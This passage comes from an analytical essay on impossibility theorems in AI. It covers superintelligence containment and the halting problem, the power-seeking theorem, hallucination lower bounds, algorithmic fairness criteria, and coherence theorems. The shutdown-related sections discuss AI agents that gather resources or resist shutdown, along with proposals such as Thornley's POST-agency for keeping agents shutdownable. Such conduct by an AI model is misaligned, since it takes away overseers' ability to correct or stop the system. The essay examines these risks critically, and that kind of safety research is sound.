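Two of the paper's authors worked at a Max Planck institute. The Max Planck Society announced the result in a January 2021 press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, and declared that it would be "fundamentally impossible to control" a superintelligent AI. The Next Web published *Containment algorithms won't stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) a day later. The OECD's *Scientists Warn of Uncontrollable Superintelligent AI Risk* (2021), an AI incident monitor entry with a machine-written summary, lists the warning as a "credible future hazard". As in ProPublica's article, the narrower claim, that no *single* algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm, comes further down in the press release.

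Meanwhile the paper had become more cautious. In a preprint, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle. They also conceded that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for all practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war, though they doubted that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence. In the published version, Alfonseca and colleagues kept the title but wrote of "total" containment. They also added a paragraph on approximate solutions, concluding that a checker would at best have an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

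Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied in February 2021 in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. They pointed out that engineers study particular programs and never need a procedure that works on all of them. A program that prints one harmless sentence and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program is meant to block this reply, but designers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The CSER researchers add that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, and hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle for that reason. Roman Yampolskiy, who believes that advanced AI is uncontrollable, concedes in *On Controllability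 of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

The definition of containment is also stricter than safety requires, because a control strategy has to allow all harmless behaviour as well as block all harmful behaviour. A checker that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless within an hour would never let anything harmful through, provided it has the right definition of harm, and Turing's theorem does not rule out such a checker. It would also block some harmless behaviour, perhaps so much that the AI becomes useless, but that is a practical question the theorem does not address.

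*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) develops the reply into a design. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always stops. If its inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, and one could in principle check the output for each. This is impossible in practice, since even a 300-bit input has more possible values than the observable universe has atoms. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a judge program that inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The guarantee fails if the network runs in an open-ended loop, as AI agents do, because the judge may never receive an output. They restore it with, for example, a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps.

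This gets around the halting problem, but as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, it makes alignment decidable without solving it. The judge has to recognise harm, which is most of the original problem, and an output can have effects long after the program has stopped. The reply from CSER includes a similar warning that complex programs can have unintended consequences even if nothing in computability theory prevents people from predicting them.

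Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, are among the few to consider the two fields together. A table in their survey lists dozens of results, including the fairness theorem and the containment theorem, both marked as proven. They class the fairness theorem as a trade-off, which leaves a designer several options that each require giving something up. They class the containment theorem as a limit on deduction, which rules out only certainty, and they conclude that results of this kind deny "100%-guarantees". They also found that some theorems were too specific or had implicit assumptions that limit their application. Their table marks Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable as less than rigorous, holding "under degenerate conditions". An opinion piece in Scientific American nevertheless cited Yampolskiy for the claim that "we now know there is no solution"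 to the control problem or the alignment problem.

### The power-seeking theorem as a credential

People have used the power-seeking theorem more to make concerns about AI credible than to set a limit on design. One alignment researcher often cited the 2021 paper when explaining to people at DeepMind, especially reinforcement learning specialists, why an AI might seek power. A formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for that audience than Omohundro's informal one. The researcher also thought that convincing machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard would help the field coordinate on not building artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities).

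The paper is a fair reference for the claim that the worry involves more than a projection of human instincts. But it cannot show that no design escapes, because the theorem is about *most* reward functions and so allows exceptions. In the example with four end states, a designer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can give shutdown the highest reward. Doing the equivalent in a real system may be very hard, but the theorem provides no evidence on that.

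### Two arguments against whole research programmes

Two papers from 2025 go much further. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility": safe AI systems are too rare to find, too hard to verify, impossible to learn from data and too complex to store in a network, and training for capability works against safety. The pillars are meant to confirm a paradox. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for complex behaviour, but Yao argues that making a system safe would require examples covering every rule, which developers couldn't produce without that list.

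The paradox's reasoning would also imply that networks cannot learn to recognise cats. Nobody can list the rules for that either, yet networks learn it from incomplete examples because they generalise. They still make mistakes, and Yao argues that the more capable a system is, the more damage it could do, so the error rate that society can tolerate shrinks towards zero. This is a serious point, but it is a judgement about risk rather than a logical contradiction, since the tolerable rate reaches zero only in the limit of unlimited capability.

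The pillars often rely on inferring something about one system from a result about all systems. Yao argues that safe policies have "measure zero" among all possible policies, which means that a random draw would almost never hit one. But training does not draw policies at random, and a deliberate choice can land on a set of measure zero, as when someone picks a whole number from the real numbers. Yao also argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means that no method can do it quickly in every case unless a widely held conjecture is false. A particular system may still be easy to verify, especially if someone designed it to be.

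The second paper, Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, is easier to test because its central theorem has a short proof. The theorem is that any neural network capable of useful work in the real world must have catastrophic failures spread densely among its inputs. A "catastrophe" here is a point where a tiny change in the input causes a drastic change in behaviour. The proof runs roughly as follows:

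1. Almost every smooth function is full of such points.
2. Real-world tasks are too, as adversarial examples show, so a useful model has to learn unstable functions.
3. Neural networks can approximate any continuous function, including the unstable ones.
4. Any useful network must therefore exhibit dense catastrophic failures.

The conclusion does not follow from universal approximation, which is a property of a whole family of networks. It means that for any continuous function, some member of the family comes close to it. A small network that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit belongs to such a family. It has no unstable points, even though other members of the family behave erratically, because its output always rises by 1.8 for each degree of input.

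Yao could reply that converting temperatures is too simple to count as a real-world task. The argument then depends on the claim that real tasks are unstable, and adversarial examples are evidence against that claim. An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph of a cat, that someone has altered imperceptibly so that a model changes its answer. People still see a cat, so the right answer hasn't changed. The model is unstable where the task is stable. This instability is a real weakness of neural networks, but it means that the model has failed to learn the task, whereas Yao presents it as a result of learning the task well.

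The premise about smooth functions is also false. Yao attributes it to Hassler Whitney's theorem on the singularities of typical smooth maps of the plane. These singularities lie along curves, so they are not dense, and the map folds over at them without a jump in its output. Yao makes a similar mistake about the most common networks, whose output consists of many flat pieces, by treating each boundary between pieces as a potential catastrophe. The simplest such function returns zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one, so moving from −0.001 to 0.001 crosses the boundary but changes the output by only 0.001.

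Yao uses this theorem to derive corollaries that are supposed to "eliminate entire research programs". These programs include interpretability, which is the study of how networks work internally, oversight through debates between AI systems, and the use of AI in alignment research. Yao argues in much the same way each time that the method fails because it requires a universal approximator, and universal approximators fail catastrophically. If the theorem is unproven, so are the corollaries. Yao also lists automated safety verification as impossible, although in *The Alignment Trap* Yao had cited Reluplex, an algorithm that verifies properties of particular networks, as promising for bounded problems.

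### "Mathematically inevitable" again

In September 2025 the wording of the 2016 headline came back, this time about *hallucinations*, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by researchers at OpenAI, proved a lower bound on how often a model must make errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − δ

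The misclassification rate is how often someone would be wrong if they used the model's probabilities to judge whether statements are valid, given an even mix of valid statements and random false ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from calibrated. Calibration here refers to how well the model's probabilities match its training text, not how it treats groups.

For example, a question about an obscure person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose similar questions in the training text are always answered with a date, but this person's birthday does not appear. A model that gives all 365 dates the same probability has a misclassification rate of one half and a δ of zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent, and the model is wrong 364 times out of 365. A model that always answers "I don't know" has the same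 misclassification rate, but its δ is 1 because it puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in the text. The bound is then just below zero, and the model is never wrong.

The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect errors in *base models*, which have been through only that stage. They state that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", and note that a database of questions and answers with a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. They think hallucinations persist after later training largely because of how developers test models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model scores better by guessing. They propose penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earned one point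 and an error lost nine, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its answer was more than 90 per cent likely to be correct.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a misconception. The company answers, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain."

Two weeks later, Computerworld published *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws* (Swain, 2025), which reported that OpenAI had acknowledged constraints that better engineering could not overcome. As evidence, Swain quoted a short form of the bound, that the error rate is at least twice the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues use a similar form in their introduction, but with a sign for "approximately". The short form leaves out δ, the term that lets a model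 escape the bound by abstaining. Swain also quoted a passage on ChatGPT's hallucinations as if it came from the paper, but it comes from the blog post that calls inevitability a misconception.

Parra Moyano (2025), in *LLMs will hallucinate forever*, an article for the business school IMD, had already presented the paper as confirmation that hallucination is not a bug that anyone can fix. A guide from the Illinois Tech library now tells students that hallucinations are inevitable, and cites both the paper and the Computerworld article. But Carey (2025), in *Why Chatbots Still Hallucinate*, reported for UC Today that the problem lay in tests that reward guessing.

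In both 2016 and 2025, researchers proved that one kind of design must have a particular fault, and the headline omitted that the proof covered only that kind. The 2016 headline is easier to defend, because the designer of a risk score can usually only choose which fairness test to fail. A language model can avoid all falsehoods by declining to answer, although this makes it less useful. OpenAI reports that on a test of factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined 1 per cent and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, and its share of correct answers was only slightly lower, at 22 per cent compared with 24 per cent.

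## The view that a theorem shows one of its conditions should go

A proof that several conditions conflict creates a dilemma only if all of them matter. Much of the early writing on the fairness theorems assumed they all do, and described a trade-off in which every choice is unfair in some way. A few philosophers asked whether fairness requires equal error rates at all. If it doesn't, a designer can drop that condition without doing anything wrong.

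### Long's case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair. The main example is a teacher who grades two sections of a course, in which every paper deserves either an A or a B. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so a B is right 80 per cent of the time in both sections. But the false positive rate, the share of students deserving an A who got a B, is 10 per cent in section 1 (2 of 20) and 40 per cent in section 2 (4 of 10).

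One of these four students, whom Long calls Filbert, complains that being in section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert can complain about the mistake but has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, where a B was also wrong 20 per cent of the time. Long argues that if a gap between two groups gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group, nobody can complain about the gap, and the gap alone does not make the procedure unfair. In Long's next example, the teacher grades section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which 3 are wrong. The false positive rate there is then 15 per cent, still far below the 40 per cent in section 2, but Filbert now has reason to prefer section 2.

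Filbert might answer that he should be grouped with the students in section 2 who deserved an A, 40 per cent of whom did not get one, rather than with everyone who got a B. Long's argument still holds, but only because the teacher applies one rubric and would have given Filbert's paper the same grade in either section. But then more of the papers that deserved an A must have looked like B papers in section 2 than in section 1. That would be an accident in a classroom, but it may not be among defendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes an argument by the philosopher Grant that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Those among them who would not reoffend therefore have trouble showing it.

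Long's other argument concerns what equal false positive rates would require in practice. Suppose that a correct decision costs nothing, that wrongly detaining someone does harm F, and that wrongly releasing someone does harm M. Detention then does less expected harm than release only when the person's risk is above

F/(F + M).

If wrongful detention is four times as bad as wrongful release, the threshold for detention is 80 per cent, whatever a group's base rate. But to equalise false positive rates with a calibrated score, a court has to lower the threshold for the group with the lower base rate or raise it for the other group, regardless of how much the errors harm their members. Long imagines a programme that gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so some of them would miss out on money that white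 defendants with the same risk receive.

Long is not defending COMPAS. Long thinks that detention may do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which would justify a higher threshold for detaining them. Long also suspects that COMPAS is miscalibrated as a measure of reoffending, because it predicts arrests and the police may arrest some groups more readily than others. The false positive rate can also matter indirectly, because when a large share of a community's harmless members are in jail, each further detention may do more damage than the last.

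### Coins of known bias

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven proposed criteria by checking which of them a plainly fair procedure violates. In his example, each person randomly receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50 per cent.

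Suppose the coins fall out as follows, and land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with an 80 per cent chance of heads | 10 | 10 |
| Coins with a 20 per cent chance of heads | 10 | 30 |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Positive predictive value | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
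| False negative rate | 2 of 10 (20%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

The algorithm wrongly predicts heads for two people in each room. Coins land tails for 10 people in room A and 26 in room B, so the false positive rates differ. Yet if any two people had swapped rooms, each would have received the same prediction, so it is hard to see whom the algorithm has treated unfairly.

In Hedden's own example, ten of the eleven criteria fail even though the base rates are equal. Room A has 12 coins with a 75 per cent chance of heads and 8 with a 12.5 per cent chance, and room B has 10 coins at 60 per cent and 10 at 40 per cent. Half the coins in each room land heads. But in rooms A and B respectively, the false positive rates are 30 and 40 per cent, the false negative rates 10 and 40 per cent, and the positive predictive values 75 and 60 per cent. These differ because the coins in room A have chances further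 from 50 per cent, which makes them easier to predict.

This makes Hedden's argument independent of the impossibility theorems. The theorems show that at least one condition must be given up, and Hedden uses the coin example to try to identify which conditions were never necessary. The example rules out every condition except calibration, which Hedden supports, with some hesitation, because without it the same score would be different evidence about members of different groups.

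Even calibration may be less secure than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Hu that a score calibrated for one pair of groups, such as men and women, will not be calibrated for every group its subjects belong to unless it predicts perfectly. The same score can then indicate one probability for men and women overall and a different probability for young men in one city.

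### Replies to Long and Hedden

The coin example is meant to show only that the criteria are not *necessary* for fairness, and one counterexample is enough for that. It can do this even though, as Hedden admits, rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and do not influence what their members are like. Hedden also describes a version in which people acquire their features through some earlier injustice before going at random into the two rooms, and the algorithm still does not wrong anyone because of their room.

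The random assignment limits how far this version helps, because it removes the link between the injustice and the group that critics of COMPAS care about. If discrimination partly explains one group's higher arrest rate, a score that reproduces the difference may carry the old injustice into a new decision. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman calls this *compounding injustice* and holds that it gives a decision-maker a moral reason to act differently, though other reasons can outweigh it. According to a reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the criteria might be necessary for some of the most widely used systems, even though they are not necessary for every system.

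Hedden answers by separating the algorithm from what people do with it. Charging drivers to enter a city's centre at rush hour may burden poor commuters, but the city can cut their taxes instead of abandoning the charge. Similarly, a government could leave a fair score alone and change the bail rules or pay reparations. Hedden concedes that such remedies are sometimes politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm. In those cases, the result for a defendant in Broward County would be close to what the critics wanted.

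Hellman also argues that error rates are morally relevant, but does not require them to be equal. Whoever sets a cut-off decides how much worse it is to jail a harmless person than to release a dangerous one, and fairness requires the same judgement for Black and white defendants. If the ratio of false positives to false negatives differs between groups, that suggests the judgement may have differed, but does not prove it, because the ratio also depends on base rates. In the table above, one cut-off applies to everyone, yet room A has two errors of each kind and room B has two false positives and six false negatives. Hellman's position is compatible with Long's and Hedden's, and it gives an auditor a reason to investigate unequal error rates.

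Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, make the same kind of argument against calibration. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, which in their cases requires a practice to leave one group worse off than another. In their first example, Ann and Bob choose films using a website's estimates of how likely they are to enjoy each one. Watching a good film is worth 1, watching a bad one −1, and not watching 0, so both should watch whenever the chance of enjoying the film is above 50 per cent. The estimates are calibrated for women but not for men. Bob therefore watches films he should have skipped and skips films he should have watched. Men in general do worse than women, so the lack of calibration is unfair in this example.

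Their second example is a judge who decides on parole using a label of high or low risk. The only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended. If this happens to the same share of harmless men and harmless women, neither group is worse off, even though the label cannot then be equally predictive for both. This depends on averaging the harm over harmless prisoners alone. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over all prisoners would require different error rates, though still not calibration.

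The disagreement with Hedden is narrower than it seems, because Hedden requires calibration only of scores. The judge's label lacks calibration, but the score behind it can be perfectly calibrated, with a different cut-off for each sex. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects the calibration requirement more generally. It argues that in ordinary hiring people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that algorithms should be held to the same standard.

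Weakening a condition, rather than dropping it, can also avoid the impossibility. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) replaces calibration with a weaker condition, Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractive properties and is compatible with equal error rates in nontrivial cases.

Long and Hedden establish that a gap in false positive rates is not proof of unfairness, but the gap could still be harmful in a given courtroom, depending on how much damage a false positive does and why the groups differ.

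### Eckersley and the single utility function

Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has its own impossibility theorems. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) used them to argue that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people should not have a utility function, a rule that ranks all possible outcomes by giving each a score. Eckersley cites the two fairness theorems as similar results, and lists risk scores in criminal justice among the systems that face such conflicts.

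One theorem that Eckersley takes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius combines four plausible conditions. Let a number stand for how well a life goes, with anything above zero worth living:

1. Some population in which everyone has an excellent life, say at 100, is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living, however large.
2. Raising everyone in the excellent population to 101 and adding many people at 1 does not make things worse.
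3. If the added group is large enough, it would be at least as good for everyone in this mixed population to be at 2.
4. It would be better still for all of them to be at 3.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that the huge population at 3 is better than the excellent one. But lives at 3 are barely worth living, so step 1 implies that the huge population is not better. Therefore, no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four conditions.

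Philosophers usually argue for giving up one of the ethical conditions. Some accept, for example, that enough lives barely worth living can outweigh a smaller number of excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree about it so deeply. Training on human feedback does not avoid the problem, since a system that ranks every outcome must still violate at least one of the ethical conditions. Eckersley therefore keeps those conditions as far as possible and gives up the requirement to rank every outcome, so that the system can treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare.

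Two theorems set a minimum on how much uncertainty this requires. The conditions form a circle, each requiring one population to be at least as good as the one before it. The first theorem is that at least two comparisons in the circle must be undecided, because if only one were, the others would chain together and decide it. The second applies to a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one condition in the circle, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1. With n conditions, at least one therefore has a probability of at least 1/n of being broken, which is 25 per cent for the four above.

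In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy restates the same theorems as part of an argument that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Eckersley takes them as advice on design, but an AI that follows this advice still needs a way to decide what to do when it cannot rank two actions. It could do nothing, though in a hospital short of ventilators that is also a choice about who lives. It could instead ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better action. Eckersley concedes that none of these four options is ideal.

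Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended goal will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain goals will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. Neither conjecture has a proof, and the second has a problem, because an agent that is unsure which reward function is right, and expects to find out, has a direct reason to want power as the power-seeking theorem defines it. Such power helps under many reward functions. The agent may tolerate others more readily while also keeping more options for itself.

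### The coherence theorem dispute

Eckersley recommends building AI systems without a complete ranking of outcomes. Many writers on AI risk have held that a capable system could not stay that way, because any agent that does not maximise *expected utility* (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) will make choices that are bad by its own standards. They often attributed this claim to "coherence theorems", and concluded that advanced AI would pursue goals single-mindedly, gather resources and resist shutdown.

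Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up what the cited theorems actually prove. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are sets of outcomes with probabilities attached, and proves that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness.* Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
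- *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when the same chance of some third lottery is mixed into both.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem does not mention bad choices or exploitation. Other results on the usual list do. Dutch book arguments concern bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who overlooked completeness in his argument.

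Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains an extra dollar. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a *preferential gap*, and Eckersley has the same thing in mind when describing people as torn between two outcomes. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so it is a substantive condition, though it can seem trivial because an agent with two options has to pick one.

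The standard case against gaps is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent owns the egg and has a gap between the egg and the album, and another between the album and the egg minus a dollar. It may swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It has then lost a dollar, even though it knew in advance which trades were coming.

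Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't force it to make both trades. It can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, it keeps the album after giving up the egg, and it loses nothing by doing so because it did not prefer the cheaper egg to the album.

The policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent foresees the trades, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose an agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. It would not have done so if both were worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires it to take C. Taking C would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned A down.

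One critic commenting on the post called the definition of a coherence theorem odd. The critic wrote that every theorem has assumptions and that an English summary cannot list them all. The critic also supplied a small theorem about an agent that will name a price for moving between any two situations. If no cycle of moves loses the agent money overall, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it falls well short of expected utility, and the critic agreed that it assumes completeness, because the agent always has a price. They ended up agreeing on what the theorems prove and differed mainly on whether earlier writers had made a serious error by leaving completeness out. The omission seems serious, because the rest of the argument depends on completeness.

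John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) later gave an explicit theorem about an agent that moves through a deterministic world and has values about the world's state at some final time. The agent chooses each step based only on the time and the current state, so it could follow Thornley's policy only if the state included a record of what it had turned down. Like the theorems on Thornley's list, this theorem constrains agents of a kind already specified in its set-up.

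Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, also concludes that the argument from exploitation to expected utility fails, but finds that the way it fails helps show how to model advanced AI. Thornley and Bales therefore weaken one argument for expecting AI to have dangerous goals, but don't settle whether it will have them. Even Thornley's critic thought the case for goal-directed AI had to rest on other grounds, and that plausible ones exist.

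### The cost of dropping a condition

Equal false positive rates are a standard that people apply to a score. Someone convinced by Long or Hedden can stop applying it without any engineering work. Any harm falls on defendants, who would still face the gap in error rates that ProPublica found.

Completeness is a different kind of condition, because it describes what an agent is like. If Thornley is right, capable agents *can* have gaps in their preferences, but whether a particular AI system has them depends on its training, which may push towards complete preferences. Grace (2021) had already argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments point to a pressure towards goal-directedness. This claim is weaker than saying that goal-directedness is necessary, and is largely unaffected by Thornley's point about the theorems. The power-seeking theorem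 also still assumes completeness, because its agents maximise a sum of rewards, which ranks every pair of futures. It therefore does not cover agents with gaps, but applies as before to agents without them.

Developers who want to drop completeness have to build agents that lack it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent could prefer earning more to earning less before a shutdown at noon, but would have no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent would maximise expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would then see no value in an action whose only benefit was to make an early shutdown less likely, and any drawback would be a reason not to take that action.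 Thornley argues that this would keep agents useful and easy to shut down. The proof assumes an agent that already has these preferences, so developers would still have to find a way to train them in and check that they had succeeded.

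## The view that small relaxations remove most of the conflict

The fairness theorems rule out exact equality, which hardly anyone asks for in practice. An auditor estimates error rates from a sample and will normally accept some difference between groups. On this view, the theorems are true but exact equality was the wrong demand, and most of the conflict disappears once each test has a margin. How much of the conflict actually disappears depends on the size of the margin and which test gets it.

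### Near-solutions in the COMPAS numbers

In the earlier example based on Broward County, equal PPVs of 60 per cent and equal FNRs of 35 per cent left the two groups with FPRs of 45 and 28 per cent. Suppose the PPV is now allowed to be 65 per cent in the first group and 55 per cent in the second. In the first group, the number of correct labels stays at 663 while wrong labels fall from 442 to 357, and the FPR falls to 36 per cent. In the second group, wrong labels rise from 338 to 415, and the FPR rises to 34 per cent. The gap shrinks from 17 points to about 2. The total number of wrong labels hardly changes, because the adjustment mostly moves them from one group to the other.

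A PPV of 65 per cent for one group of defendants and 55 per cent for the other is a large concession. The largest gap is smaller if the difference is spread over all three measures. With PPVs of 63 and 57 per cent and FNRs of 38 and 32 per cent, the FPRs are 38 and 33 per cent, so no gap exceeds 6 points. But if the PPV and FNR gaps are limited to 5 points, the FPRs are 7 points apart. Whether the label passes therefore depends on whether the limit is 5 or 6 points, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

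Chouldechova had made the general point in the paper that proved the impossibility. She plotted the error rates that are arithmetically possible for Black defendants if their PPV may differ from the white defendants' 59 per cent by up to 5, 10 or 12.5 points, and found the region of possible rates "quite large" even for small differences. On the counts behind her plot, the FPRs would be 15 points apart if both groups had the white defendants' FNR and the same PPV. The gap would fall to 8 points if the PPV were 5 points higher for Black defendants, and to 1 point if it were 10 points higher.

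### The fairness region

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into a general method. A practitioner supplies the two base rates and the largest acceptable gap in each measure, and the method finds every combination of rates that stays within those gaps. Bell and colleagues call this set the *fairness region*.

They start with accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, in place of the PPV, because accuracy gives an exact formula. Let the base rates differ by d, and let the FPR, the FNR and the accuracy each differ by up to γ. The region then covers this share of all possible pairs of error rates:

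4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

If two groups had identical error rates, their accuracies would differ by d × (FPR − FNR), where d is the gap between their base rates. The margins allow a difference of up to 2γ in either direction, so the region is a band on either side of the line where the FPR equals the FNR. With Broward County's gap of 12 points, the region covers 31 per cent of all (FPR, FNR) pairs at a margin of 1 point, 56 per cent at 2 points and 97 per cent at 5 points.

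These figures overstate what the margin achieves, because equal accuracy and equal error rates are compatible even without a margin. A label with an FPR and an FNR of 30 per cent in both groups is right 70 per cent of the time in both, whatever the base rates. The conflict involves the PPV. Bell and colleagues found no formula for that case, so they had a computer count the solutions, with every rate rounded to a whole per cent.

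The margins tested were 0, 2, 5 and 10 points. With no margin, solutions exist only where the base rates are equal, as the theorem requires. Across all pairs of base rates, the number of solutions rises from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 points. These totals depend on the rounding, so they are mainly useful for comparison. A margin of 5 points still allows many solutions when the base rates are up to 20 points apart. Solutions are most common when both base rates are near 50 per cent, so groups at 40 and 50 per cent have more of them than groups at 10 and 20 per cent. They also become more common as the PPV rises.

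At Broward County's base rates, it is possible for the two groups to differ by no more than 5 points on each of PPV, FNR and FPR. For example, PPVs of 78 and 73 per cent and FNRs of 52 and 48 per cent give FPRs of 14 and 12 per cent. But this shows only that the numbers are consistent, and achieving them would still require an accurate enough tool.

### Five datasets and a limited number of places

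Bell and colleagues tested whether such solutions exist in real data, using Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school records, Taiwanese loans, a Bangladeshi diabetes questionnaire and the American Community Survey. They chose 16 outcomes to predict and compared groups by characteristics such as sex, race and education, which gave 32 combinations of outcome and characteristic. They also limited how many people could get a positive label, as a school does when it has a fixed number of tutoring places.

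For each combination and each number of places, an optimisation program looked for a set of people to label. The set had to contain 30 per cent errors, a figure the researchers chose arbitrarily, and the FPR, FNR and PPV of each group had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The program succeeded for every number of places in 15 of the 32 combinations, for some in 14, and for none in three.

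| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Places, as a share of all people, for which a fair set exists |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, by sex | 44% and 49% | Any |
| Travel time to work, by race | 49% to 69% | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes risk, by sex | 90% and 45% | 5% to 10% |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27% and 9% | None |
| Loan default, by education | 11% to 25% | None |

Bell and colleagues conclude that fairness on several measures at once is much more attainable than people had believed. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the program was given data on who would default and could place its 30 per cent of errors wherever they balanced the rates. A trained model does not have this control over its errors. Bell and colleagues say that the experiment establishes only that a suitable set exists, and that the next step is to find a model that selects it.

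They also found that having fewer places can make fairness easier. They reason that a well-calibrated tool with few places labels only the people it is surest about, which raises the PPV and so enlarges the region. A less encouraging reason is that when places are scarce, nearly everyone who needs one misses out, so every group's false negative rate is close to 100 per cent and a test of their ratio is easy to pass.

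A hypothetical tutoring programme has 100 places for two groups of 1,000 students each. Without tutoring, 500 students in the first group and 300 in the second would fail. The first group gets 40 places, 28 of which go to students who would fail, and the second gets 60, 42 of which go to students who would fail. The PPV is 70 per cent in both groups, and the FPRs are 2.4 and 2.6 per cent. The FNRs are 94 and 86 per cent, a ratio of 0.91, so this allocation passes all three tests. Yet a student who would fail without tutoring has a 14 per cent chance of getting a place if they are in the second group and a less than 6 per cent chance if they are in the first.

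### Trained models in four public programmes

*Recall*, the share of people in need whom a programme reaches, equals 1 − FNR. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, compared groups by the ratio of their recalls, partly because ratios of false negative rates are hard to interpret when places are few. In the tutoring example, the groups' recalls are very unequal.

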